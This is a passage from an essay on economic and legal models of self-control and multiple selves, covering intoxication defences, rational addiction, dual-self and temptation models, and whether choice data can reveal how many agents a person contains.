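The threat of punishment can deter the woman at six, while she is sober, by giving her a reason to drink less, or at midnight, when she is drunk, by giving her a reason not to drive. At six she is likely to underestimate how much she will want to drive later. At midnight the threat works only if she cares what happens to her once she is sober, and she may be thinking more about driving now.

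In *R v Brown* (2022), Canada's Supreme Court limited how far people can be blamed for the earlier choice to take an intoxicant. After taking alcohol and magic mushrooms, Matthew Brown broke into a stranger's house in Calgary and seriously injured her. The trial judge accepted that he had no conscious control over his actions and acquitted him. An appeal court convicted him, but the Supreme Court restored the acquittal and struck down a statute that denied this defence to people who committed violent crimes after intoxicating themselves. It held that choosing to take an intoxicant can't simply replace the guilt required for an assault, because the person may have had no reason to expect that he would lose control and hurt someone.

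Parliament passed a statute about six weeks later. People who become violent in such an extreme state are now guilty if they were seriously negligent in how they took the alcohol or drugs. In deciding this, a court must consider whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the loss of control and the harm. Blame therefore still rests on the earlier choice, but now depends on how dangerous that choice was.

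Neither the decision nor the statute excuses ordinary drunkenness. The woman who drove home could steer, brake and find her own street, so she couldn't use Brown's defence just because she forgot the journey.

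## How do the main formal models divide or unite the person?

Courts have to treat the woman at the bar as one defendant, but economists can model her as any number of selves, and since the 1950s they have tried most of the possibilities. In some models one agent follows a single plan, and in others two or more selves play a game against each other. Nearly all the models are meant to explain why she drinks more than she intended.

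### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually follow a consistent plan. In their model, a person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where c is how much of the addictive good she consumes, y is how much she consumes of everything else, and S is a stock left by past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock changes like this:

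change in S = c − dS

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each period. If the woman has seven drinks every Friday and a fifth of the stock fades each week, S settles at 35, because at that level seven units fade each week and she adds seven.

With a harmful good, a larger stock makes her worse off however much she drinks now, but it also makes another drink more valuable to her. She foresees both effects, so the full price of a drink is what the bar charges plus the harm the drink will do her later. She picks the pattern of drinking that gives her the most utility over her lifetime.

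Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if drinking more now leads her to drink more later. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when

(r + 2d) × A > B

where r is the rate at which she discounts the future, A is how much the stock adds to the appeal of another drink, and B is how quickly the harm from extra stock mounts up. A high r or d makes addiction more likely because the later harm then weighs less in her decision.

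If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold below which her drinking dwindles to nothing and above which it climbs to a high level. A stressful period can push someone over the threshold permanently, which is how Becker and Murphy explain why some soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam stayed addicted at home. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, because heavy drinking today makes sense mainly as part of a plan to drink heavily tomorrow. Once she plans to stop, she has much less reason to drink today.

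To explain binges, Becker and Murphy add a second stock to their model. They suppose that eating builds up both an appetite for more eating, which fades quickly, and weight, which fades slowly and makes a person want to eat less. Eating rises until the added weight curbs it, then falls until the person is thin enough to start again. A single plan can therefore produce a cycle that looks like two personalities taking turns.

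As evidence that addicts look ahead, they cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head in the United States fell by 34% in the 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. The drop is good evidence that many smokers care about distant harm. But it doesn't show that they feel no conflict about smoking, since a person with two selves could also respond to the report. Their sharper prediction is that addicts who learn of a future price rise will cut down before it happens, which people who ignored the future would not do.

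To apply the model to a single evening, we can let S be the alcohol the woman has already had. She knows at six that each drink will make the next more appealing. If she goes out anyway, she plans on seven drinks and books a late taxi. In this model she has no reason to hide her car keys from herself, because someone with a consistent plan never gains by removing one of her own options, and she loses if it is one she intends to use.

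Becker and Murphy reject the approach of other economists who explain such precautions as a struggle for control between different personalities. They compare a drinker who says she wants to stop but can't with an unmarried man who says he wants to marry but can't. They argue that each will change after finding a way to make the benefits exceed the costs. That may well be true of a smoker who tries chewing gum and then a clinic, but it is much less convincing about someone who pays to stop herself from doing what she will later want to do.

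### Cues that change what a drink is worth

The stock in that model builds up over time, but the woman may start wanting a drink as soon as she walks into the bar. In *A Cue-Theory of Consumption*, Laibson (2001) starts from experiments in which people or animals repeatedly consume something when a cue is present, until the cue alone raises the value of consuming more. He builds this into a model of one rational agent, who may pay to avoid cues.

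A simple version is u(c − λx), where c is the number of drinks, x is the strength of the habit attached to a cue, and λ is positive when the cue is present and zero when it is absent. Suppose the bar is a cue with λx = 1, and u(−1) = 4, u(0) = 10 and u(1) = 12. A drink then raises the woman's utility from 10 to 12 at home and from 4 to 10 at the bar. The bar makes her worse off whether or not she drinks, but it triples her gain from a drink, from 2 to 6.

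If each drink does her 4 units of later harm, she won't drink at home and will end up with 10. At the bar she will drink and end up with 6, so she should be willing to give up as much as 4 to stay away. At six o'clock she already thinks she ought to drink if she goes to the bar, which means her avoidance doesn't show a sober self restraining a drunk one. Avoiding a temptation is therefore weaker evidence of two agents than it seems. In this simple version, she wouldn't pay to lock up her keys while remaining among the cues, and at breakfast she would have no reason to think she had chosen badly.

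### A hot mode that overrides preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, keep one agent but let her malfunction. Most of the time she is in a cold mode and plans sensibly. With some probability p, cues switch her into a hot mode, in which she uses the drug whatever she would otherwise prefer. If she plans to abstain, her prospects are worth

u + p × b + δ × [(1 − p) × V(n − 1) + p × V(n + 1)]

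If she plans to use, they are worth

u + b + δ × V(n + 1)

Her level of addiction is n, which goes up a step when she uses and down a step when she doesn't. V(n) is the value of the rest of her life from that level, δ is how much she values the next period relative to this one, u is the benefit she gets from her way of life, and b is the immediate pleasure of using. In the cold mode, she also chooses her way of life. She can expose herself to cues, avoid them, or enter rehabilitation, which costs money but prevents her from using during that period.

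Suppose an evening at the bar is worth 20 to the woman, dinner at a friend's house is worth 10, a heavy drinking session gives her 8 in immediate pleasure, and becoming more addicted lowers her future well-being by 40. A planned session at the bar is worth 20 + 8 − 40 = −12, so she never plans one. If p at the bar is 0.2, going there and meaning to stay sober is worth 20 + 0.2 × (8 − 40) = 13.6. She goes, and drinks heavily one Friday in five. If p rises to 0.4 as she becomes more addicted, the bar is worth only 7.2. The evening at her friend's house, where p is 0.05, is worth 8.4, so she goes there instead.

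This explains precautions and regret without a second agent. It also specifies exactly when drinking is a mistake. Drinking is the right choice for her if b is at least δ × [V(n − 1) − V(n + 1)], the future loss from going up a level when she could have gone down. Otherwise, any drinking she does in the hot mode is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel prove that abolishing the hot mode would make no difference to someone who would always choose to use anyway, but would benefit someone at a level where she would rather not use and might be triggered. Bernheim and Rangel (2005) conclude in *From neuroscience to public policy* that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake, and both can be true of the same person at different times.

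The hot mode is very crude, though. A person in it doesn't weigh anything, yet the craving methadone patients varied their bids with the item and the quantity. People well over the driving limit in the New York bar also chose consistently between sliders and dumplings, so both groups had preferences of some kind. The model may describe a relapse in front of the drug better than it describes a drunk woman deciding how to get home. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the model also doesn't explicitly consider how people recover without treatment. The paper proposes that experience erodes the rewards of using as people get older and strengthens their control over the urge.

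### Affect first, then willpower

Loewenstein and the economist Ted O'Donoghue divide the person into two systems that act together. A summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity explains that the affective system, which covers emotions and drives, comes into play first, and the deliberative system then moderates it through willpower. Affect responds mainly to short-term outcomes. We can write the choice as picking the option x that maximises

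U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)]

U is an option's value according to deliberation, M is its value according to affect, and x* is the option with the highest M. The term in brackets is how far x falls short of x* on M, and h is the willpower effort required for each unit of that shortfall.

In the made-up numbers from the start, the taxi is worth 10 to the sober woman, and the extra drinks and car are worth 0. If we use her drunk values of 3 and 8 as the affective ones, taking the taxi overrides affect by 5. With h at 1, the taxi scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the car scores 0, so she takes the taxi. If drink raises h to 3, the taxi scores 10 − 15 = −5, so she takes the car.

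A hot state could therefore act in two ways, by strengthening the affective system's desire or by making willpower harder to exert. The woman's choice can't show which happened, because it depends only on the product of h and the gap. An h of 1 and a gap of 15 would also bring the taxi down to −5. An experimenter could try to separate the two effects by giving her a tiring mental task, which should affect willpower more than desire.

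Unlike a model in which selves take turns, this one also predicts compromises. Suppose deliberation favours two drinks and affect favours seven, and the loss to each system is the square of the distance from its preferred number. The woman then has (2 + 7h)/(1 + h) drinks, which is three when h is 0.25 and six when h is 4. If people often have four drinks in such cases, a model of two selves alternating control describes their behaviour poorly.

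But two systems are not necessarily two agents. One could rewrite the formula as a single utility function containing both U and M, with h depending on the person's state. The affective system needs no beliefs about the deliberative one and does nothing to defend itself.

### A new planner at every moment

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described a person who makes a new plan at each date and may not follow the old one. The self at time t maximises

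D(0) × u(t) + D(1) × u(t + 1) + D(2) × u(t + 2) + …

where D gives the weight of a reward at each delay. Unless the discounting is exponential, the selves can disagree, even though they have the same tastes and the same attitude to delay.

*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a simple pattern of this kind, in which the value of anything later than now is multiplied by an extra discount factor, β. In the earlier example, the woman chooses between drinks worth 50 and a clear head worth 100. If β is 0.4 and there is no other discounting, at six she values the drinks at 20 and the clear head at 40, because both are in the future. At midnight the drinks are immediate, so she values them at 50 and the clear head still at 40, and her preference reverses as before.

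Laibson's lecture *Intertemporal Choice Theory* (2018) distinguishes naive people, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated people, who correctly predict that they won't. A naive woman plans to leave early and then stays. A sophisticated woman treats her midnight self as the next player in a game, works out what that player will do, and chooses her best move now, which may be to lock something up. The lecture also quotes a comedy routine in which Night Guy stays up as late as he likes and Morning Guy suffers for it. Morning Guy can't retaliate because Night Guy has already gone.

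Strotz's selves are good candidates for agents because they can anticipate each other, but the model creates far too many of them. A sober woman at six and the same sober woman at seven are as separate as the sober and drunk ones. The model also gives alcohol no special role. Alcohol could enter by lowering β, which would fit the hints of greater impatience in the Milan experiment, but then the reversal would come partly from her state and not only from the passage of time. It is hard for a model based only on delay to explain Loewenstein's childbirth example, in which the women changed their minds only after labour began.

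### A planner and many doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, recast Strotz's model to add ways for people to control themselves. They compare a person to an organisation and draw on the economic theory of how an owner controls a manager with different aims. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining why it gave Thaler the Nobel prize in economics, describes the doer in their model as short-sighted, while the planner cares about the person's whole life.

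At time t, the doer maximises its own utility, Z(t), which depends on what the person consumes then. The planner maximises

V(Z(1), Z(2), …, Z(T))

and so gets its satisfaction only through the doers. It can change what a doer wants, for instance by making it feel guilty, or it can limit what the doer is able to do.

At midnight the doer values the drinks and car at 8 and the taxi at 3, so it would choose the taxi if guilt lowered the value of the first option by more than 5. But if the guilt spreads to all drinking, it will spoil the two drinks the planner was happy to allow. Giving the keys to a friend lets the woman keep that pleasure, but she won't have the car in an emergency. The model therefore explains why people adopt blunt rules such as never driving to a bar, which a rational addict would find needlessly restrictive.

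Thaler and Shefrin's planner is still there at midnight and may be trying to stop the doer, whereas in Strotz's model the midnight self has replaced the one from six o'clock. Thaler and Shefrin's model therefore fits someone who feels torn while she is ordering better than someone who feels no conflict until breakfast.

Shefrin (2025) calls the planner-doer model the first formal economic model with two systems, and compares it with Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. *Unfinished business* (2020) says that the original version left out the roles of temptation and of mental accounting (treating money differently depending on what it is earmarked for), and that a 1988 version added some of what was missing. The model also leaves out drunkenness. The doer is short-sighted whether sober or drunk, so a modeller has to add that alcohol makes the doer harder to control.

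### A game with a short-sighted opponent

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, turn self-control into a game between one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Each short-run self cares only about the present. The long-run self enjoys the same momentary pleasures, but it also counts the later ones, and it can pay a cost to change what the current short-run self wants. In a simple version, the game has the same solution as adding up, over all periods,

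δ^t × [u(chosen) − γ × (u(most tempting) − u(chosen))]

and choosing the plan with the highest total. The long-run self pays γ for each unit of immediate pleasure it makes the short-run self forgo.

Suppose the drinks and car are worth 8 to the woman at midnight but cause later harm worth 12, while the taxi is worth 3 and causes no harm. Driving is then worth 8 − 12 = −4 overall. If γ is 1, the taxi is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so she takes it. If γ is 2, the taxi is worth 3 − 10 = −7, so she drives.

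If she has locked up her keys, nothing tempts her, and the taxi is worth the full 3. With γ at 1, she would therefore give up as much as 5 to have the keys locked away, even though she would have resisted anyway. In Strotz's model, a sophisticated person gives something up to remove an option only if some later self might take it. In the present model, a person also does so to avoid the effort of resisting. Gul and Pesendorfer's single-agent model of temptation makes a similar prediction.

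Fudenberg and Levine's slides *Variable-Lived Short-Run Selves* (2009) list what models of this kind can explain, including a wish for fewer options and the effect of mental load on decisions. Psychologists had found that people whose minds are busy give in to temptation more easily, which fits a higher γ. Alcohol might well work in the same way, though the slides don't list it.

They also identify a serious problem. If a short-run self lives for exactly one evening, it gives full weight to a pleasure at eleven and none to a hangover the next morning, whereas people respond to delay more smoothly. They solve this by letting each short-run self live for a random length of time. If a self has a 10% chance of ending in any hour, a pleasure three hours away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of its value.

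Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, address another weakness of the earlier model. In that model, the effort of resisting didn't depend on how much self-control a person had recently used, so the woman would find her tenth refusal as easy as her first. The effort could also depend too heavily on how often she made decisions. If effort is the square of the temptation, resisting one temptation of 10 takes 100 units of effort, but resisting ten temptations of 1 takes only 10. She could therefore make self-control almost effortless by deciding minute by minute. That seems implausible, because people find it hard to keep resisting a temptation that stays in front of them.

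### What can the hot self do?

The models differ most in what they let the person do in the hot state.

| Model | Does the hot self look ahead? | Can it act strategically? | Is its choice a preference or a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Yes | It has no opponent | A preference |
| Laibson's cue theory | Yes | It has no opponent | A preference |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No | No | A mistake, if she would have abstained when cold |
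| Loewenstein and O'Donoghue | Very little | No | A compromise between two systems |
| Strotz | Yes | Yes, towards later selves | A preference of the self at that moment |
| Thaler and Shefrin | No | No | A preference of the doer, which the planner may oppose |
| Fudenberg and Levine | No, or a short way in later versions | No | A preference, which the long-run self can pay to change |

Of these seven models, only Strotz's gives later selves the foresight for the two-way strategic dealings that would point to two agents. Even his model doesn't predict that the woman at midnight will sabotage next Friday's plan, because next Friday's drinks are still too distant to tempt her. To sabotage it, she would need both foresight and a lasting preference for driving whenever she is drunk, and none of the models gives her both without an addition.

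Evidence that drunk people regularly make such arrangements would give researchers a reason to model a far-sighted drunk self. In most models so far, the hot self cannot plan ahead. That assumption keeps the mathematics manageable and may be roughly right for very drunk people, but it is probably wrong for anger, since an angry person can plan revenge for months.

The last column matters to anyone deciding whether to help. Suppose the woman drinks heavily one Friday in five. For Becker and Murphy, a law that closed the bar early would take away something she had reason to choose. Bernheim and Rangel could regard the same law as protecting her from a malfunction. Both judgements depend on which of her choices the modeller assumes express what she wants, and the modeller makes that assumption before looking at any data on her drinking.

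### Little people in the head

Critics complain that such models explain a person's behaviour by putting smaller people, or homunculi, inside her. If we are told that the woman gave in because her doer is short-sighted, we learn little more than that she gave in. If her planner resists temptation because it has good self-control, we still need to explain how it controls itself, and giving it a planner of its own would only raise the same question again.

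The psychiatrist George Ainslie raises a related objection to theories that pair a far-sighted process with a short-sighted one. In *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), he observes that they imply each of us has a steady, rational self that a primitive process occasionally attacks. In his own account, interests bargain with each other over time, and no rational self stands above them.

Economists who model a person as several selves usually treat the selves as tools for calculation. Thaler and Shefrin say only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Fudenberg and Levine's game has the same solution as a problem in which one agent maximises utility minus a cost of self-control, so removing the two selves changes none of the predictions. Fudenberg and Levine think their model fits the brain better than some rivals do, but they call the fit crude.

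Calling the model a mere device answers the objection to its homunculi, but it means giving up any claim that the woman really is two agents. Someone who makes that reply can't then cite the model's good predictions as evidence for separate selves. Fudenberg and Levine's game can't be such evidence anyway, because its one-agent version predicts just as well.

Dennett has defended homunculi on the condition that each is simpler than the person it helps to explain. Thaler and Shefrin's doer easily meets this condition, since it cares only about the present. Their planner is a harder case, because it foresees the future and cares about the person's whole life, which is most of what we wanted to explain. Strotz's selves do worse, because each is about as clever as the person. Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode is the simplest, but it isn't an agent, because it has no preferences of its own.

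## Can choices alone show how many agents there are?

Fudenberg and Levine's two selves make the same predictions as one agent who loses utility by exercising self-control. Selves who take turns are even easier to redescribe as one agent. If "the car while drunk" and "the car while sober" count as different options, the woman at the bar never contradicts herself. The state-dependent utility function u(x, s) distinguishes options in this way.

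### What the rewriting costs

The drawback is that her sober choices no longer tell us anything about her drunk ones. Suppose there are three drinks, and a menu is any set of options open to her. There are three menus of two drinks and one of all three, so she could choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different ways. Only six of these fit a fixed ranking, because there are six ways to rank three drinks. If we watch her choose from every menu both sober and drunk, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns.

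| Description | Patterns it allows, out of 576 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, whatever her state | 6 |
| One ranking, with each drink labelled by her state | 36 |
| Two agents, one sober and one drunk | 36 |
| One ranking, with each drink labelled by her state and by the menu | 576 |

Labelling the drinks by state makes the theory allow six times as many patterns, but it still rules out the 540 in which she contradicts herself within a state. The two-agent description allows the same 36 patterns, so these choices can't favour either description. The last row shows that relabelling can go too far. If gin offered with beer counts as a different option from gin offered with beer and water, a single utility function can always be found to fit her choices, so the theory predicts nothing.

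Sometimes a new label is justified. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the medium slice when there is also a large and a small one, but the small slice when the large one is gone. This looks inconsistent if he cares only about size, but it makes sense if he also dislikes looking greedy, because taking the medium slice looks greedy only when it is the largest one left.

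We accept that explanation because we already know that people care about looking greedy. Similarly, we can measure the woman's state with a breathalyser before she chooses anything. If we instead infer her state from her choice, by saying that she drove because she was in a driving mood, we can explain anything she does.

### How many rankings does a person need?

Kalai and colleagues imagine an observer who sees what someone picks from every menu but knows nothing about the circumstances. The observer tries to explain the choices with several rankings of the options, so that each pick is the best thing on the menu according to at least one ranking. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options.

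To prove this, suppose the bar serves gin, beer, wine and water, and the woman doesn't pick water when all four are available. We can model her as three selves, each of which ranks a different alcoholic drink first and water second. Whenever she picks gin, the gin self explains it, and the same goes for beer and wine. If she picks water, at least one of the other drinks must have been missing. If wine was missing, for example, the wine self took water, its second choice. The same argument works for any number of options, using any option she doesn't pick from the full menu in place of water.

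With four drinks, there are 11 menus of two or more and 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Three selves can explain every one of them, including one she produced by rolling dice, so we would learn nothing about her by finding that three selves fit her choices.

Finding that two rankings explain a person's choices could tell us a lot, especially when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice patterns needing fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero as the number of options, N, grows. By their formula, with 20 options, fewer than one pattern in 500 can be explained by fewer than 19 rankings. If two rankings explained all of someone's choices among 20 options, we would have found a real regularity. It would be even more impressive if a simple condition, such as blood alcohol level, determined which ranking applied.

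But even two rankings and a simple condition for switching between them needn't mean two agents. Kalai and colleagues describe a diner who orders chicken when the choice is chicken or steak, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this if the diner switches between them depending on whether frog's legs are offered. But the usual interpretation is that frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, so one diner has learned something about the steak.

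The number of rankings can also be misleadingly high or low. The guest who takes the second-largest slice follows one simple rule, but explaining his choices among 16 slices takes four rankings. Suppose the woman takes the safest way home if it is safe enough, and otherwise the most enjoyable one. She has two motives, but one ranking explains her choices, with the safe enough options at the top in order of safety and the rest below in order of enjoyment.

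### Allowing only two selves

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, allow a person exactly two rankings and a rule for which one "owns" each choice. If wine ranks first on a long menu, the same ranking must also place it first on any shorter version of that menu that includes it. So if someone picks wine from the long menu and something else from the shorter one, the same ranking can't own both choices.

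So no two selves taking turns could produce some kinds of behaviour. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a woman likes cocktails best, then wine, then water, and likes alcohol-free imitations least. She also feels she can't justify a real cocktail if the menu has an alcohol-free one, or real wine if it has alcohol-free wine.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Cocktail, wine, water | Cocktail |
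| The same, plus an alcohol-free cocktail | Wine |
| The same, plus alcohol-free wine as well | Water |

All three drinks she picks were on the shortest menu, so no two of these choices can come from the same self, and she would need three selves. But we have described one woman with one ranking and a scruple, so the failure of a two-self theory doesn't have to mean that there are more selves.

If nobody measures the woman's blood alcohol, it is also hard to work out what her second self wants. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi consider a case in which one self makes every choice between two options, while either self may choose from longer menus. An observer can work out the first self's whole ranking, but only the parts of the second self's ranking that show up in choices the first wouldn't have made. If both selves would take crisps over nuts and olives, her taking crisps doesn't show which self chose.

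A model with a fixed set of selves can still yield definite predictions. In *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025), an executive self divides resources between an impulsive self and a cooler one, and each then buys a more extreme bundle than it would if it controlled the whole budget.

### Selves who decide together

So far, each self has chosen alone. If several selves decide together, that can explain even the circular choices among gin, beer and water at midnight. Suppose three selves rank the drinks as follows and settle each choice by majority vote.

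| Self | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gin | Beer | Water |
| B | Beer | Water | Gin |
| C | Water | Gin | Beer |

Gin beats beer by two votes to one, beer beats water, and water beats gin. Each self's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A cycle in her choices can therefore rule out a single consistent midnight self, but not several selves who vote.

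*Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015) studies a large family of voting rules. Their main requirement is that a winning option can't lose because one self comes to like it more. Given the right mix of selves, nearly every rule in the family can produce any pattern of choices. With only two rankings, many patterns become impossible. For example, two selves choosing among three drinks under these rules can't produce the circle, because the self with more weight wins every choice between two drinks.

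The strength of the selves' preferences might matter as well as their order. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision, the theory typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves. One exception is when the selves' utilities are added up, because the total is itself a utility function and the person will never contradict herself. The problem arises when the way the utilities combine depends on the menu of available options.

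Ambrus and Rozen also measure how quickly the number of selves has to grow with a person's "mistakes", which are roughly the cases where adding or removing an option she doesn't pick changes what she picks. According to their working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), five utility functions, or selves, per mistake are generally enough under one further assumption about how preferences combine. Somebody who makes four mistakes would therefore need no more than 20 selves, a limit too high to be of much use.

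They conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn that number from choices, because researchers must get it from another source before they can use choices to test the theory.

### Two reasons to hand over the keys

Perhaps the woman's preparations for the evening would reveal more than her choices during it. At six o'clock she can keep her options open or commit herself to going home, say by giving a friend her keys and bank card. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, compare two explanations of such commitments.

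In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, there is one agent who finds temptation tiring. Each option has a value u, which is what it would be worth if nothing tempted her, and a temptation value v. At midnight she picks the option with the highest u + v. At six, a menu is worth

max(u + v) − max v

where each maximum is over everything on the menu. This equals the u of the option she will pick, minus the effort of resisting the most tempting one.

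The other explanation develops Strotz's idea that a later self takes over. At midnight that self picks the option with the highest v + A × u, where A is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When A is low, the later self cares little about what the woman wanted at six. At six she judges the outcome by u alone, so she values the menu at the average u of what the later self will choose. Dekel and Lipman call this a random Strotz model.

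Suppose going home has u = 10 and v = 0, and drinking on has u = 4 and v = 3.

| | Gul and Pesendorfer | Random Strotz |
|---|---|---|
| Going home at midnight scores | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10A |
| Drinking on scores | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 4A |
| What she does | Always goes home | Drinks on if A is below ½, otherwise goes home |
| Value at six of leaving the choice open | 10 − 3 = 7 | (½ × 4) + (½ × 10) = 7 |
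| Value at six of committing to go home | 10 | 10 |

In both models she would give up as much as 3 to commit herself. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, as in Fudenberg and Levine's, she commits to avoid the effort of resisting. In the random Strotz model, she commits because she fears that half the time her later self would keep drinking.

The match holds for any menu. Let W(A) be the highest value of v + A × u on the menu. As A rises, W(A) rises at a rate equal to the u of the option the later self would choose. Adding up those values of u from A = 0 to A = 1 therefore gives W(1) − W(0), which is max(u + v) − max v, the formula for Gul and Pesendorfer's model. In the example, W rises from 3 to 10, a difference of 7. A researcher therefore can't tell this random Strotz model from Gul and Pesendorfer's by asking her to compare menus at six, however many she compares.

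Watching what she does at midnight can help tell the two models apart. If she always goes home, Gul and Pesendorfer's model fits, and if she drinks on half the time, the random Strotz model does. But midnight choices alone aren't generally enough, because the strength of temptation might vary in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Suppose the v of drinking on is 8 on half of all Fridays and 3 on the rest. She then drinks on half the time, as the random Strotz model predicts.

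Her choices about whether to commit would now distinguish her from someone in the random Strotz model. On the Fridays when she gives in, the open evening is worth 12 − 8 = 4 to her, and on the others it is worth 10 − 3 = 7, for an average of 5.5. She would give up as much as 4.5 to commit, compared with 3 in the random Strotz model, because she wants to avoid both giving in and the effort of resisting. Researchers therefore need to observe both her commitments and her later choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) reaches a similar result in another setting, where preferences over menus can't separate a person's private information from the intensity of scrutiny, but adding her later choices can.

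### Watching people who wanted to commit

Collecting both kinds of choice from the same person is hard, because someone who commits herself never faces the temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem with a lottery. In her experiment, 120 people in New York watched a changing number on a screen for about 45 minutes and earned $2 for each of five prompts they answered correctly. They could also read a strange true story by another participant, but reading it meant losing the payment for one prompt.

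Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and deciding during the task. The lottery then assigned the arrangements, and people who had asked for no access often got to decide during the task instead.

Forty-three people ranked no access first, deciding for themselves second and guaranteed access last. Both of Dekel and Lipman's models allow this ranking, so Toussaert also asked people to guess, for a reward, whether someone with the same ranking as theirs would read the story. She didn't pay them for predicting their own behaviour, because that would have given them a reason to change it. Only one of the 43 guessed that such a person would read it. After the lottery, 27 of the 43 could decide for themselves, and one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who could decide.

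So most of these people wanted protection from a temptation that they expected to resist and did resist. That fits costly self-control much better than a later self who frequently takes over. A small chance of giving in could justify a small payment for commitment, but a one-in-27 chance of losing $2 is an expected loss of only about 7 cents, and the 43 were willing to pay the equivalent of 14 cents on average to have no access. These sums are tiny, and the group shrank from 43 to 28 when Toussaert counted only preferences that people would pay for.

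She also looked for signs of effort. Among people who could decide whether to read the story, 32% answered every prompt correctly, compared with 52% of those without access. Resisting the story may have distracted the people who could read it. However, people's rankings had affected which arrangement they got, and after adjusting for this the difference was only marginally significant. The participants were resisting gossip in a laboratory, presumably sober, so the results don't show whether a drunk woman's later self takes over.

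### What would give the number a meaning?

Even a model that fits someone's choices perfectly can leave the number of agents open. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, suppose that a person takes the best option with probability p and otherwise chooses at random, favouring options that are attractive or come easily to mind. The probability that she picks option x is

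p × (1 if x is best, otherwise 0) + (1 − p) × w(x) / (the sum of w over the menu)

where w(x) is the pull of x when she isn't thinking carefully. Suppose the taxi is best, p is 0.6, and w is 1 for the taxi and 3 for the car. She then takes the taxi with probability 0.6 + (0.4 × ¼) = 0.7.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that if the model is right, the frequencies of choices among two and three options reveal p, the ranking and the relative sizes of w exactly. But they also point out that the formula has several interpretations. The woman would make the same choices if she had two selves, one of which was in charge 60% of the time. She would also make them if she were one agent who remembered past experience well enough to choose the best option 60% of the time, or who followed somebody else's recommendation 60% of the time.

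Other evidence could separate these explanations. A researcher could ask her at midnight, before she chooses, what happened the last time she drove home from the bar. If she takes the car mainly on nights when she can't answer, and switches to the taxi when reminded, failed recall explains her behaviour better than a second self does. If removing a friend's advice changes how often she takes the taxi, she was probably following that advice. If she remembers everything, hears the advice and still wants the car whenever she is drunk, the two-self interpretation looks better, though one agent whose tastes depend on her state would behave the same way.

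Measuring her effort, through brain activity or her performance on another task, could help decide between Gul and Pesendorfer's model and the random Strotz model. If going home takes effort, she is probably resisting temptation, but if it takes none, her midnight self may have wanted to go home. Even if a scan showed two brain systems at work, that wouldn't by itself show that there are two agents.

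Counting two agents would be most meaningful if the selves that researchers inferred from her choices also differed in ways that could be checked without relying on those choices, such as what each self remembers or plans to do next Friday.

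## Do people in one state bind or bargain with themselves in another?

When the woman at the bar gives a friend her keys at six o'clock, her sober self is planning against her drunk one. To pass the fourth of the five tests, her drunk self would also have to plan against her sober one.

### A contest for control

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) describes smokers who carry no cigarettes, so that they have to ask other people for each one. He says they behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco. The first may be in control most of the time, but the second can spoil the plan by taking control only occasionally.

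A change of mood doesn't always produce a contest like this. In his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) imagines someone booking a hotel room who knows he will want to watch a late film. He may make sure the room has a television, or he may ask for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. A guest who asks for a television lets his later preferences decide, as people do when they plan on ice cream in July, while a guest who asks for a room without one tries to frustrate them.

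In the ordinary case, Schelling says, it is as if a referee looked after all of a person's moods and treated them fairly. In the other case, the selves take turns without a referee, and at least one of them cares strongly about what happens during another's turn. He concludes that they are playing a strategic game but can hardly negotiate, because they are never present at the same time.

His most dramatic example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs the men not to burn him, and three sailors have to hold him down. Afterwards he seems to bear them no grudge. He knows throughout what will happen if nobody seals the wound, so a false belief can't explain the reversal. He is terrified and wants the men to stop, but he makes no plans against his calmer self.

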